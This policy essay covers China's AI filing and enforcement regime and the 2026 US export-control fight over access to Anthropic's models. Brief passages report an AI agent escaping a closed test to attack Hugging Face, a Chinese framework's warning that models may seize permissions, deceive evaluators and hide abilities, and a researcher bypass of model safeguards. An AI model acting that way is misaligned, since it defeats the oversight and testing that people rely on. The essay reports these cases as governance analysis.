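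AI tests are easier to repeat in one respect, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model for years. The Gujarat engineers had to reach a plant within days of the audit, before its pollution changed. But they used the same standard equipment as the auditors, while two teams testing an AI model for dangerous abilities may get different results because one is better at drawing those abilities out. A disagreement between the teams therefore wouldn't prove that either had lied.

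Regulators can learn very little about AI from the size of the effect in California. Inspectors visiting a firm with 34 employees can often point out a hazard that nobody there had noticed, while a frontier developer usually knows more about its models than the inspector does. Researchers also could not easily repeat the study on AI developers. If ten developers had 100 serious incidents a year between them, a 9.4 percent reduction would mean about nine fewer, but chance alone would typically move the total by about ten. A catastrophe that has never happened can't be counted. Regulators would have to measure something more common, such as safety tests that developers skipped or security faults they left open.

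Publicity could also work differently for AI developers. An OSHA press release told people about a local factory they might otherwise never have read about, whereas newspapers already follow the largest AI developers closely. AI researchers have strong bargaining power even without unions, because rival companies want to hire them. But factory workers who demand safer machines are protecting themselves, while most of the people an AI model could harm don't work for the company that built it. AI employees may still press for safety out of conviction, but they have less personal reason to than factory workers do.

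Political connections are a greater concern for frontier AI than for most industries because there are few developers, they deal with senior officials, and governments see them as important to national power. Fisman and Wang found that connected companies lost their protection after workers died, but losing protection after an accident is a poor safeguard if the first serious accident could be very large.

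## How China regulates its AI developers

China is the only autocracy whose companies train models close to the frontier, so it is the most direct test of whether an autocracy controls AI developers better than democracies do. Chinese regulators watch chatbots closely, but they focus mainly on what the chatbots tell the public.

### Launching a chatbot

A company in Beijing that wants to offer its AI model to the public as a chatbot must apply to the city's branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require this of any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), which includes nearly every public chatbot.

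The company first has to assess its own model. A national standards committee set out the tests in 2024 and turned them into a national standard the next year. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first covers breaches of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongs such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

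| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The last test includes questions about Chinese history and politics, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses to discuss those subjects.

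The company sends its results, list of blocked keywords and test questions to the local office. Officials there review the documents, try out the chatbot and pass the case to the CAC's headquarters. Once the filing is complete, the chatbot must display its filing number. By February 2026 the average case in Beijing took two months, after officials began guiding companies individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Although officials call the procedure "filing", it works much like a licence because a company must complete it before launch.

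A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app with the local office. The CAC publishes running totals for both groups. The table combines figures from Cui (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

| End of | Filed services | Registered apps |
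| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | – |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Foreign companies file too. The CAC listed seven phone-based AI services in July 2026, including Apple's and Samsung's, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Beijing law firm 植德律师事务所.

The register leaves out much of what matters for safety. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 of its records and found that it lists families of models rather than individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, although R1 reasons far better. Companies seldom filed updates, and they don't have to file models they use only internally. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a closed test, so a Chinese company running the same test would not have needed a filing number.

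Other duties begin at launch. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry labels. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes two kinds of label, a notice that people can see and a marker in the file's metadata that software can read. App stores also check that a service has filed before listing it, so a company that skips the procedure loses its easiest route to customers.

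### How a draft becomes a rule

Chinese agencies can write binding rules on AI without a vote in the legislature. On 27 December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on AI that imitates a human personality and took comments until 25 January, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). Five agencies issued the final version on 10 April, and it took effect on 15 July, 200 days after the draft was published.

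Under these rules, a provider may not design a companion chatbot to replace real social contact, control users' psychology or make them dependent. It may not exploit a user's illness or age to push them into unreasonable spending, and it has extra duties towards children and old people. A companion service that reaches one million registered users must undergo a security assessment, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

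Consultation can change the text considerably. Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance* (2026) reports that the final rules on human-like AI leave out customer service bots and office tools, which the draft had covered. Officials also revised the 2023 rules on generative AI significantly in the four months between draft and enforcement. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer could do. The final rules instead require effective measures to improve the data's quality, and they exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public.

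Rules on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are at an earlier stage. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued policy guidance on agents. In July the national standards body began work on a mandatory safety standard for them, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a bulletin from the state engineering centre 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. Most Chinese technical standards are formally voluntary, but this one would be binding once it took effect.

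China has moved much more slowly on a comprehensive AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would work on one, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). In its plan for 2026, it promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, but National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists no AI law among the 14 bills due to go to the legislature. A vice-minister of justice repeated the promise in May, as did the state planning agency in July. When the legislature's standing committee met in November, it adopted laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica but none on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

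The usual defence of this delay is that industries carry different risks, so narrow rules should come first and provide experience for a general law later. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* makes this case, and argues that the rules on registration and security assessment should eventually move into higher-level legislation to give them more authority. Gaining experience first is a sensible reason to wait a few years, but there are probably other reasons for the delay. A general law would have to settle which agency is in charge and who pays when an AI system causes harm, and it might slow an industry that China's leaders want to grow. The agencies also have little need for a general law, since they can already block a chatbot they dislike.

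### Removals, inspections and prosecutions

The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces its rules partly through campaigns, which are short periods of intense enforcement separated by laxer ones. In April 2026 it announced a four-month campaign on AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The first phase targeted models that had not been filed with regulators, weak content filters, missing labels and poisoned training data, and the second targeted misuse, such as disinformation and impersonation.

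| | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Websites, apps and other products | Over 14,000 removed | Over 2,400 dealt with |
| Pieces of content removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalised | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |

The figures come from Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026) and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). They are very large compared with the AI Act's record of no fines, but they count different things. The penalised accounts and sites that Xinhua describes belonged to impersonators and to platforms hosting sexual chatbots. Leading developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba appear in the CAC's announcements as companies that tightened their controls. The campaign therefore shows that China can remove thousands of small products from its internet within months, but it provides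 very little evidence of how the CAC would treat a leading developer that broke a safety rule.

In 2026 the police inspected more established companies, which had already filed their AI models and services, and published the findings on 6 December. More than 60 percent of the companies had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data (Global Times, *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms*, 2026). At one leading developer, suppliers chose and trained the people who labelled its data, and the developer knew nothing about it. More than 200 services had not undergone the cybersecurity grading that Chinese law requires.

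In IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), the police warn companies that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety, and that a written policy is worthless, and may even count against a company, if the company can't show that anyone carried it out. This is stricter than California's law, which depends mainly on documents that developers write themselves. But news reports of the findings don't give the number of companies inspected, how the police chose them or what penalties followed. If the police chose companies they already suspected, far fewer than 60 percent of all AI companies may have these faults.

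Individuals can also face prosecution. Chinese prosecutors charged the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, over pornographic text the app's AI generated.

### Ant, Alibaba and Didi

China has treated large technology companies much more harshly than this. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a public speech. Ten days later, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. The listing was due two days later and would have raised more than $34 billion.

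The market regulator next opened a case against Alibaba, in December 2020, over its practice of stopping merchants from selling on rival sites. After a 107-day investigation, the regulator fined the company 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in April 2021, equal to 4 percent of its domestic sales in 2019.

The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a cybersecurity review of the company, and that weekend it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. In July 2022, after Didi had left the New York exchange, the regulator fined it 8.03 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for violating data laws.

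Alibaba and Didi publicly accepted their fines and didn't appeal, so the share of a fine that survives appeal (r in the expected-penalty formula) was close to 1. In contrast, appeals have delayed most of Ireland's largest privacy fines.

The easing began in April 2022. With the economy slowing, the Communist Party's leaders called for an end to the special campaign and for support for internet platforms. Didi could sign up new users again from January 2023. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan, just under $1 billion, and said they had dealt with most of the sector's main problems. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

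### Why enforcement swings

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains these swings in *High Wire* (2024). China's top leaders set priorities and leave the details to the agencies below them. While growth is the priority, an agency gains little by confronting successful companies, which can also lobby its superiors. Problems therefore build up before the leaders hear about them. Once the leaders signal that they want action, each agency has a reason to act quickly and harshly, both to show loyalty and to take authority from other agencies. Officials who think a campaign has gone too far have little reason to object, and companies rarely sue. The campaign ends when the economic damage is bad enough for the leaders to notice, and then the agencies become lenient again.

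Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, describes a steadier process in AI, in which Chinese officials wrote a series of narrow rules, each reusing tools from the last. In December 2021 the CAC and three other agencies required companies to file the algorithms that recommend content, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Rules on synthetic media followed in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023, both using the same filing system. Rules on labelling AI-generated content and on human-like AI came later. None of these rules has been delayed or revoked, as Colorado's law and President Biden's executive order were.

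The two accounts are compatible because Sheehan's mostly concerns the content of the rules, and Zhang's concerns how hard officials enforce them. A rule can be very likely to stay in force (k in the formula) while the chances of detection and punishment (d and s) vary greatly from year to year. Even the campaigns on AI have been fairly regular so far. The CAC's 2026 campaign had the same two phases as its 2025 campaign, first unfiled models and then misuse, so companies could anticipate it, whereas Ant could not have planned for the suspension of its IPO in November 2020.

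In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang argues that the rules give the public little protection and mainly signal to companies that the state supports them. She warns that this leniency could lead to serious accidents. Her theory implies that such an accident would set off a sudden and severe crackdown, while those who see Chinese regulation as steadier would expect another narrow rule. China hasn't yet had an AI accident large enough to show which prediction is right.

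An unpredictable regulator might still deter a risk-averse company, as Becker's model implies, but the company has to know what to avoid. Ant's managers could learn from its failed listing not to offend financial regulators, which is different from learning how to run a safe lender.

### Control of content and protection from accidents

Chinese officials use the phrase "AI security" for both keeping banned opinions out of a chatbot and keeping the chatbot from hurting someone. The two are easier to confuse because Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security. The legal duties differ greatly from one danger to another.

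| Danger | What is binding | What is voluntary or unfinished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned political content | Assessment before launch, filters, removal | – |
| Fraud, impersonation, harm to children | Labels, rules on human-like AI, criminal law | Industry guidelines on protecting children |
| Hacking and data leaks | Cybersecurity grading, prompt reports of larger incidents | Guide to emergencies in generative AI |
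| Help with biological or cyber weapons | General criminal and security law | Testing a model for these abilities |
| Loss of control over a model | Ethics review of some risky projects | National safety framework; standard on agents |

Incident reporting is one of the stricter duties. Since 2025, most network operators have had to report larger cybersecurity incidents to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours, whereas New York's AI law will allow 72 hours. A non-binding guide for generative AI lists both serious breaches of core socialist values and mass data leaks among the events to report at once. Engineers would not usually group the two, but both are emergencies for a regulator whose main job is controlling the internet.

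Ethics review comes closest of any duty to governing how companies develop models. Measures from March 2026 require organisations whose AI work may raise ethical risks to set up ethics committees. Outside experts must also review certain high-risk projects, according to Latham & Watkins. An earlier draft of the measures included highly autonomous decision systems among these projects. But the company's own committee does the first review, and the measures set no level of dangerous ability at which a developer must stop.

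Chinese officials know about the more extreme risks. A new version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, published on 14 September 2026, warns that models may acquire permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities, as Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports. A standards committee wrote the framework under the CAC's supervision, but companies have no legal duty to follow it.

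Two months later, Chinese and foreign experts published a more detailed set of recommendations, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work. For harms that could be widespread and irreversible, the paper recommends testing models for dangerous abilities before deployment, setting limits in advance and keeping the means to shut a model down. It lists China's targeted rules on generative AI services, labels, human-like AI and agents. It also cites a voluntary safety commitment that an industry alliance organised for Chinese developers to sign.

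Many countries besides China have gaps in how they govern AI. The same experts judged how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI and found that only about a quarter had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

To measure what Chinese developers do voluntarily, SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6 percent), and for only nine by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological dangers and loss of control.

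The 3.6 percent figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. SemiAnalysis counted different sizes of the same model separately and didn't apply a main model's results to its smaller versions. Companies may also have run tests and kept the results private. SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American developers. They would have looked better on their main models, but they might also have had many minor releases without results. It is stronger evidence that none of the companies published a full set of dangerous-capability tests, because that doesn't depend on how anyone counts versions.

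The Chinese government's own police inspections support the same conclusion. Officers found that most companies focused their safeguards on making models say fewer wrong things, and that they couldn't verify what happened to the models' outputs and data. The police may want a larger role in AI, but their findings fit the companies' incentives, since the CAC tests models' answers before launch but not what an agent could do with a stolen password.

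Parts of this system could also serve safety. The CAC could add a test for biological or cyber dangers to its pre-launch assessment, and it already has the power to keep a chatbot that fails off the market. No American state has a comparable pre-launch check. But political filtering keeps hundreds of millions of people from getting honest answers about their government, and stricter filtering wouldn't make a model less able to write malicious software.

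### "China has no real AI regulation"

China regulates its chatbot developers, though people who oppose American safety rules because of a race with China sometimes assume it doesn't. A Chinese company must get clearance before its first launch and label what its model produces, and its app can be removed from app stores. California also has labelling laws, as Mondaq notes, but California, New York and Illinois all let developers launch without clearance. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the American leaders, which is some evidence that a two-month check doesn't ruin an industry. The evidence would be stronger if companies also had to file each new version.

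China has few binding rules on the dangers that frontier safety laws address. SemiAnalysis found that its binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require risk assessments based on what a model can do. The ethics measures are a partial exception. A Chinese developer can train a much more capable model for its own use without submitting a filing, and no compute threshold applies.

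### "China regulates AI better than democracies do"

The evidence for this claim is stronger on speed. China's rules on human-like AI took less than seven months from draft to enforcement, while the EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 and postponed some of its main duties until December 2027. China's case against Alibaba took under four months, compared with 28 months for the EU's case against Google. *Democracies and Autocracies Compete to Rule the Digital World* (Raustiala, 2024), a review of a book by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, describes a Chinese state with "largely unchecked power to implement regulations". But China has so far decided not to use that power on dangerous capabilities. The EU's slower process has produced a binding duty on loss of control and weapons, which China still lacks.

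China's system covers over a thousand services, including small companion apps, while the EU's strictest duties fall on about ten developers. Which scope is better depends on the harm. China's wide coverage is probably more useful against fraud or harm to children, but examining ten companies thoroughly is better for preventing a catastrophe that only the most capable models could cause.

China's written rules have been more stable than America's, but its enforcement against large companies is less predictable. Regulators stopped Ant's listing after it had received official approval. A developer in California may not know whether Congress will preempt SB 53, but it can be fairly sure that the state won't suddenly remove its product from every app store.

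Companies in China can legally challenge a penalty by asking a higher authority to review it or by suing. They seldom challenge a powerful agency, because the same officials may decide whether to approve their next product. Enforcement is therefore quick, but an agency's mistakes usually go uncorrected. In Italy, by contrast, a Rome court corrected a mistake when it annulled the country's fine against OpenAI, though it may also have let a violator go.

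Outsiders can check much less in China than in Europe or the United States. The CAC names the services that have filed but doesn't publish their test results or the number it turned away. The assessment may be a formality that every applicant eventually passes, or it may be the strictest check on chatbots anywhere, with many applicants failing. The published totals are consistent with both. Automatic monitors exposed false pollution readings in Chinese cities, but nobody outside the government has a comparable way to check the CAC's assessments.

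## How access to advanced models was decided in 2026

Governments can also limit the danger from an AI model by restricting who may use it. The United States did this several times in 2026, mostly with Anthropic models that were unusually good at finding security flaws in software. That ability can help a bank repair its systems or help a spy break into them, so the danger depended heavily on who got access.

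Congress didn't vote on any of the decisions in the table.

| Decision | Who decided | Authority | What counted | How to challenge it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Commerce Department | Export control law | The country's group | Public comments; licence applications |
| Partners for Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Its right to choose customers | Use in cyber defence | No formal route |
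| Voluntary testing, 2 June | President Trump | Executive order | A model's hacking ability | The order creates no right to sue |
| Licence for foreign users, 12 June | Commerce Secretary | Export control law | Nationality | Licence application; lawsuit |
| Exemption for partners, 26 June | Commerce Secretary | Export control law | A place on an approved list | No known appeal procedure |
| Withdrawal of the licence requirement, 30 June | Commerce Secretary | Export control law | Anthropic's commitments | No appeal procedure in the letter |
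| Approval of partner lists, July | White House, according to press reports | Voluntary process | Unpublished | No published procedure |
| Request to withhold models from AISI, September | Office of the National Cyber Director | No legal power cited in public | Whether US officials had tested the model first | Diplomacy |

### A rule that named countries

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Buyers in 18 close allies and partners could get advanced AI chips with few limits, while buyers in rivals such as China and Russia could get almost none. Most countries were in the middle group and faced a cap on the computing power they could import. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models.

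The rule ranked countries publicly, and many governments disliked their place in the ranking. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes the administration's complaint that the rule had "stifled American innovation". For the next year the United States had no general policy on which countries could use its best models.

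### Anthropic chooses its partners

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its new model, Mythos Preview, from general release because of the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. As a private company, Anthropic could choose its customers, and organisations it left out had no formal way to object. Australia waited two months for access, according to the United States Studies Centre, a think tank in Sydney.

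The US administration opposed wider civilian access to Anthropic's Mythos while the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, kept using it, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). By May, the White House was influencing who got the most advanced systems, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

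### The voluntary process

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with developers.

A developer can ask whether its model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test. If the model qualifies, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before any outside partner gets it, and can work with officials to choose the first partners. The test covers only cyber abilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't qualify a model.

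The president's order doesn't authorise a compulsory licence for releasing models. It also gives nobody a right that a court could enforce, so a hospital that officials kept off a partner list couldn't sue under it.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic limited it to a small number of Glasswing partners. The US government and Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld and Shepardson) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the US government had approved the release.

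At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any "foreign person", wherever located, could access either model, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of Bloomberg's reporting. The term covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so it included some of Anthropic's staff in California. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company didn't comply.

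Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, Americans included, and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who represented one of Anthropic's customers.

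Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect at once and need no public consultation. The Commerce Department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Two weeks later Lutnick partly relented in a second letter, which let approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter was first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The approved list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited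 return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

Fable 5 remained offline even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5, because officials could vet a hundred organisations by name but not the general public.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. He cited Anthropic's commitments to find and fix security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved partners.

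### How dangerous was the model?

The shutdown followed a report by Amazon researchers that they had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

In his first letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, gave a fuller account, which the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the weakness, and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. According to him, the company refused, and the administration reluctantly turned to export control as a last resort.

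Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision to Congress in July. Newspapers had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026).

The government had good reason to take any weakness seriously. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that the public version was the same model with safeguards. It also accepted that no developer could make those safeguards perfect. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some commentators felt Anthropic had advertised how dangerous its model was and could hardly complain when the government believed it.

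Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness of this size, all developers would have to stop releasing models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a transparent and fair process.

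Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could match the most serious result in the Amazon report. Anthropic had still trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99 percent of cases, though it also led to harmless requests being refused more often.

The public evidence suggests that this bypass poses little danger. But most of that evidence comes from a company that was losing business every day the models were offline, and the government may hold classified evidence of a greater danger. Kessler told Congress that CAISI carries out the department's assessments, but Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards might still be too weak for so capable a model, but officials haven't made that argument in public or released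 an assessment that would support it.

Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the export controls. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was still fighting that label in court when Lutnick's letter arrived. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls.

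OpenAI's treatment counts somewhat against this theory. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and the company first released it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, now warned that limiting access to the best American models would undercut the president's strategy of winning the AI race by encouraging innovation. Officials were evidently worried about more than one company, but Anthropic had received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request.

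### Is remote use an export?

Under American rules, a company can export controlled blueprints not only by sending them to Canada but also by showing them to a Canadian engineer in California. The second case is called a "deemed export", and it can count because the engineer might take the knowledge home. Lutnick treated the use of an AI model the same way.

The Commerce Department's authority over remote use of Fable 5 is uncertain because users receive only the model's answers, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The House of Representatives also passed a bill in January 2026 to give the department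 power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked it, though legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

The government could answer that a user can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unpersuasive because the export rules don't treat ordinary software that way. Giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

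Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might fit that definition. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves in his letter and didn't say which answers or controlled items he had in mind. Most of Fable 5's answers had nothing to do with hacking.

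The government has a much stronger case for applying the rule to foreign employees who could handle the weights directly, because the weights themselves are technology. But enforcing it could backfire if those employees are the ones who would repair the safeguards.

Lutnick's choice of legal provisions was also odd. One of the two he cited concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet his order covered every foreigner. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had first completed the interagency consultation and public notice that the statute requires. Kessler later said that a letter like Lutnick's didn't need the review that other departments give to licence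 applications.

Legion LegalTech, a software company in San Jose with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June after losing access to Fable 5. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers and asked a federal judge to cancel the order. Legion dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains. No judge ruled on the argument, so the government remains free to use the same theory again.

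Future plaintiffs could face the same problem. If a shutdown lasts weeks and a lawsuit takes months, the government can end the dispute by reversing its decision before a court rules against it. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies, which makes such cases harder to win.

Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead give developers more warning by publishing a control that lists the technical abilities it considers dangerous and applies to every model that has them.

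### Allies and approved partners

The order applied to America's allies as well as its rivals. At the G7 summit in France in mid-June, Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. A US official told the New York Post that an exemption for another country would be "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026). The official said the aim was to protect American technology.

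That aim is broader than the reason in Lutnick's letter. An exemption for Britain, which shares secrets with the United States every day, would have been logical if the danger was Chinese or Russian military intelligence, but not if the aim was to keep the best models in American hands.

Some foreign access was due to return in July. Anthropic and the administration were still planning to admit 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). But Anthropic no longer seemed to be choosing participants alone. CNBC reported that the White House now had to approve the partners who got early access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, through a new programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, 2026).

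The sources were anonymous, but their account fits what officials said openly. The June order already provided for developers and officials to choose partners together. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the order's process. After an 18-day shutdown, few developers would feel free to decline an invitation from the same department.

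Few people outside the process know how access to advanced models is decided. The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that late that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the companies taking part. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

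Parts of the framework have to stay secret, because attackers could learn what to look for from a public hacking test. That is not a reason for the government to withhold the criteria for choosing partners, or a way for rejected organisations to ask for reconsideration.

US allies got some advanced tools later in the year. In November, OpenAI announced that NATO's core institutions were using its cybersecurity models, and it already worked with the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. OpenAI described these organizations as trusted defenders. It isn't clear whether the White House had to approve their access.

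### Britain's testing institute loses access

AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release, and was evaluating both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the June order cut off its access. It lost access again on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it the model beforehand. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

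A possible reason emerged later that month, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official explained that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which fits the official's account only if American agencies had tested it first.

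The official also wanted time to secure American systems before partners received the models. A short head start is defensible, because a model that can find flaws in government computers is dangerous if it leaks. But a second team of testers often finds problems that the first team missed, and it needs the model early enough to find them before release.

Weeks after the request became public, the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that AISI would again test leading models before release. Asked how long this would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported.

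### Judged like any other rule

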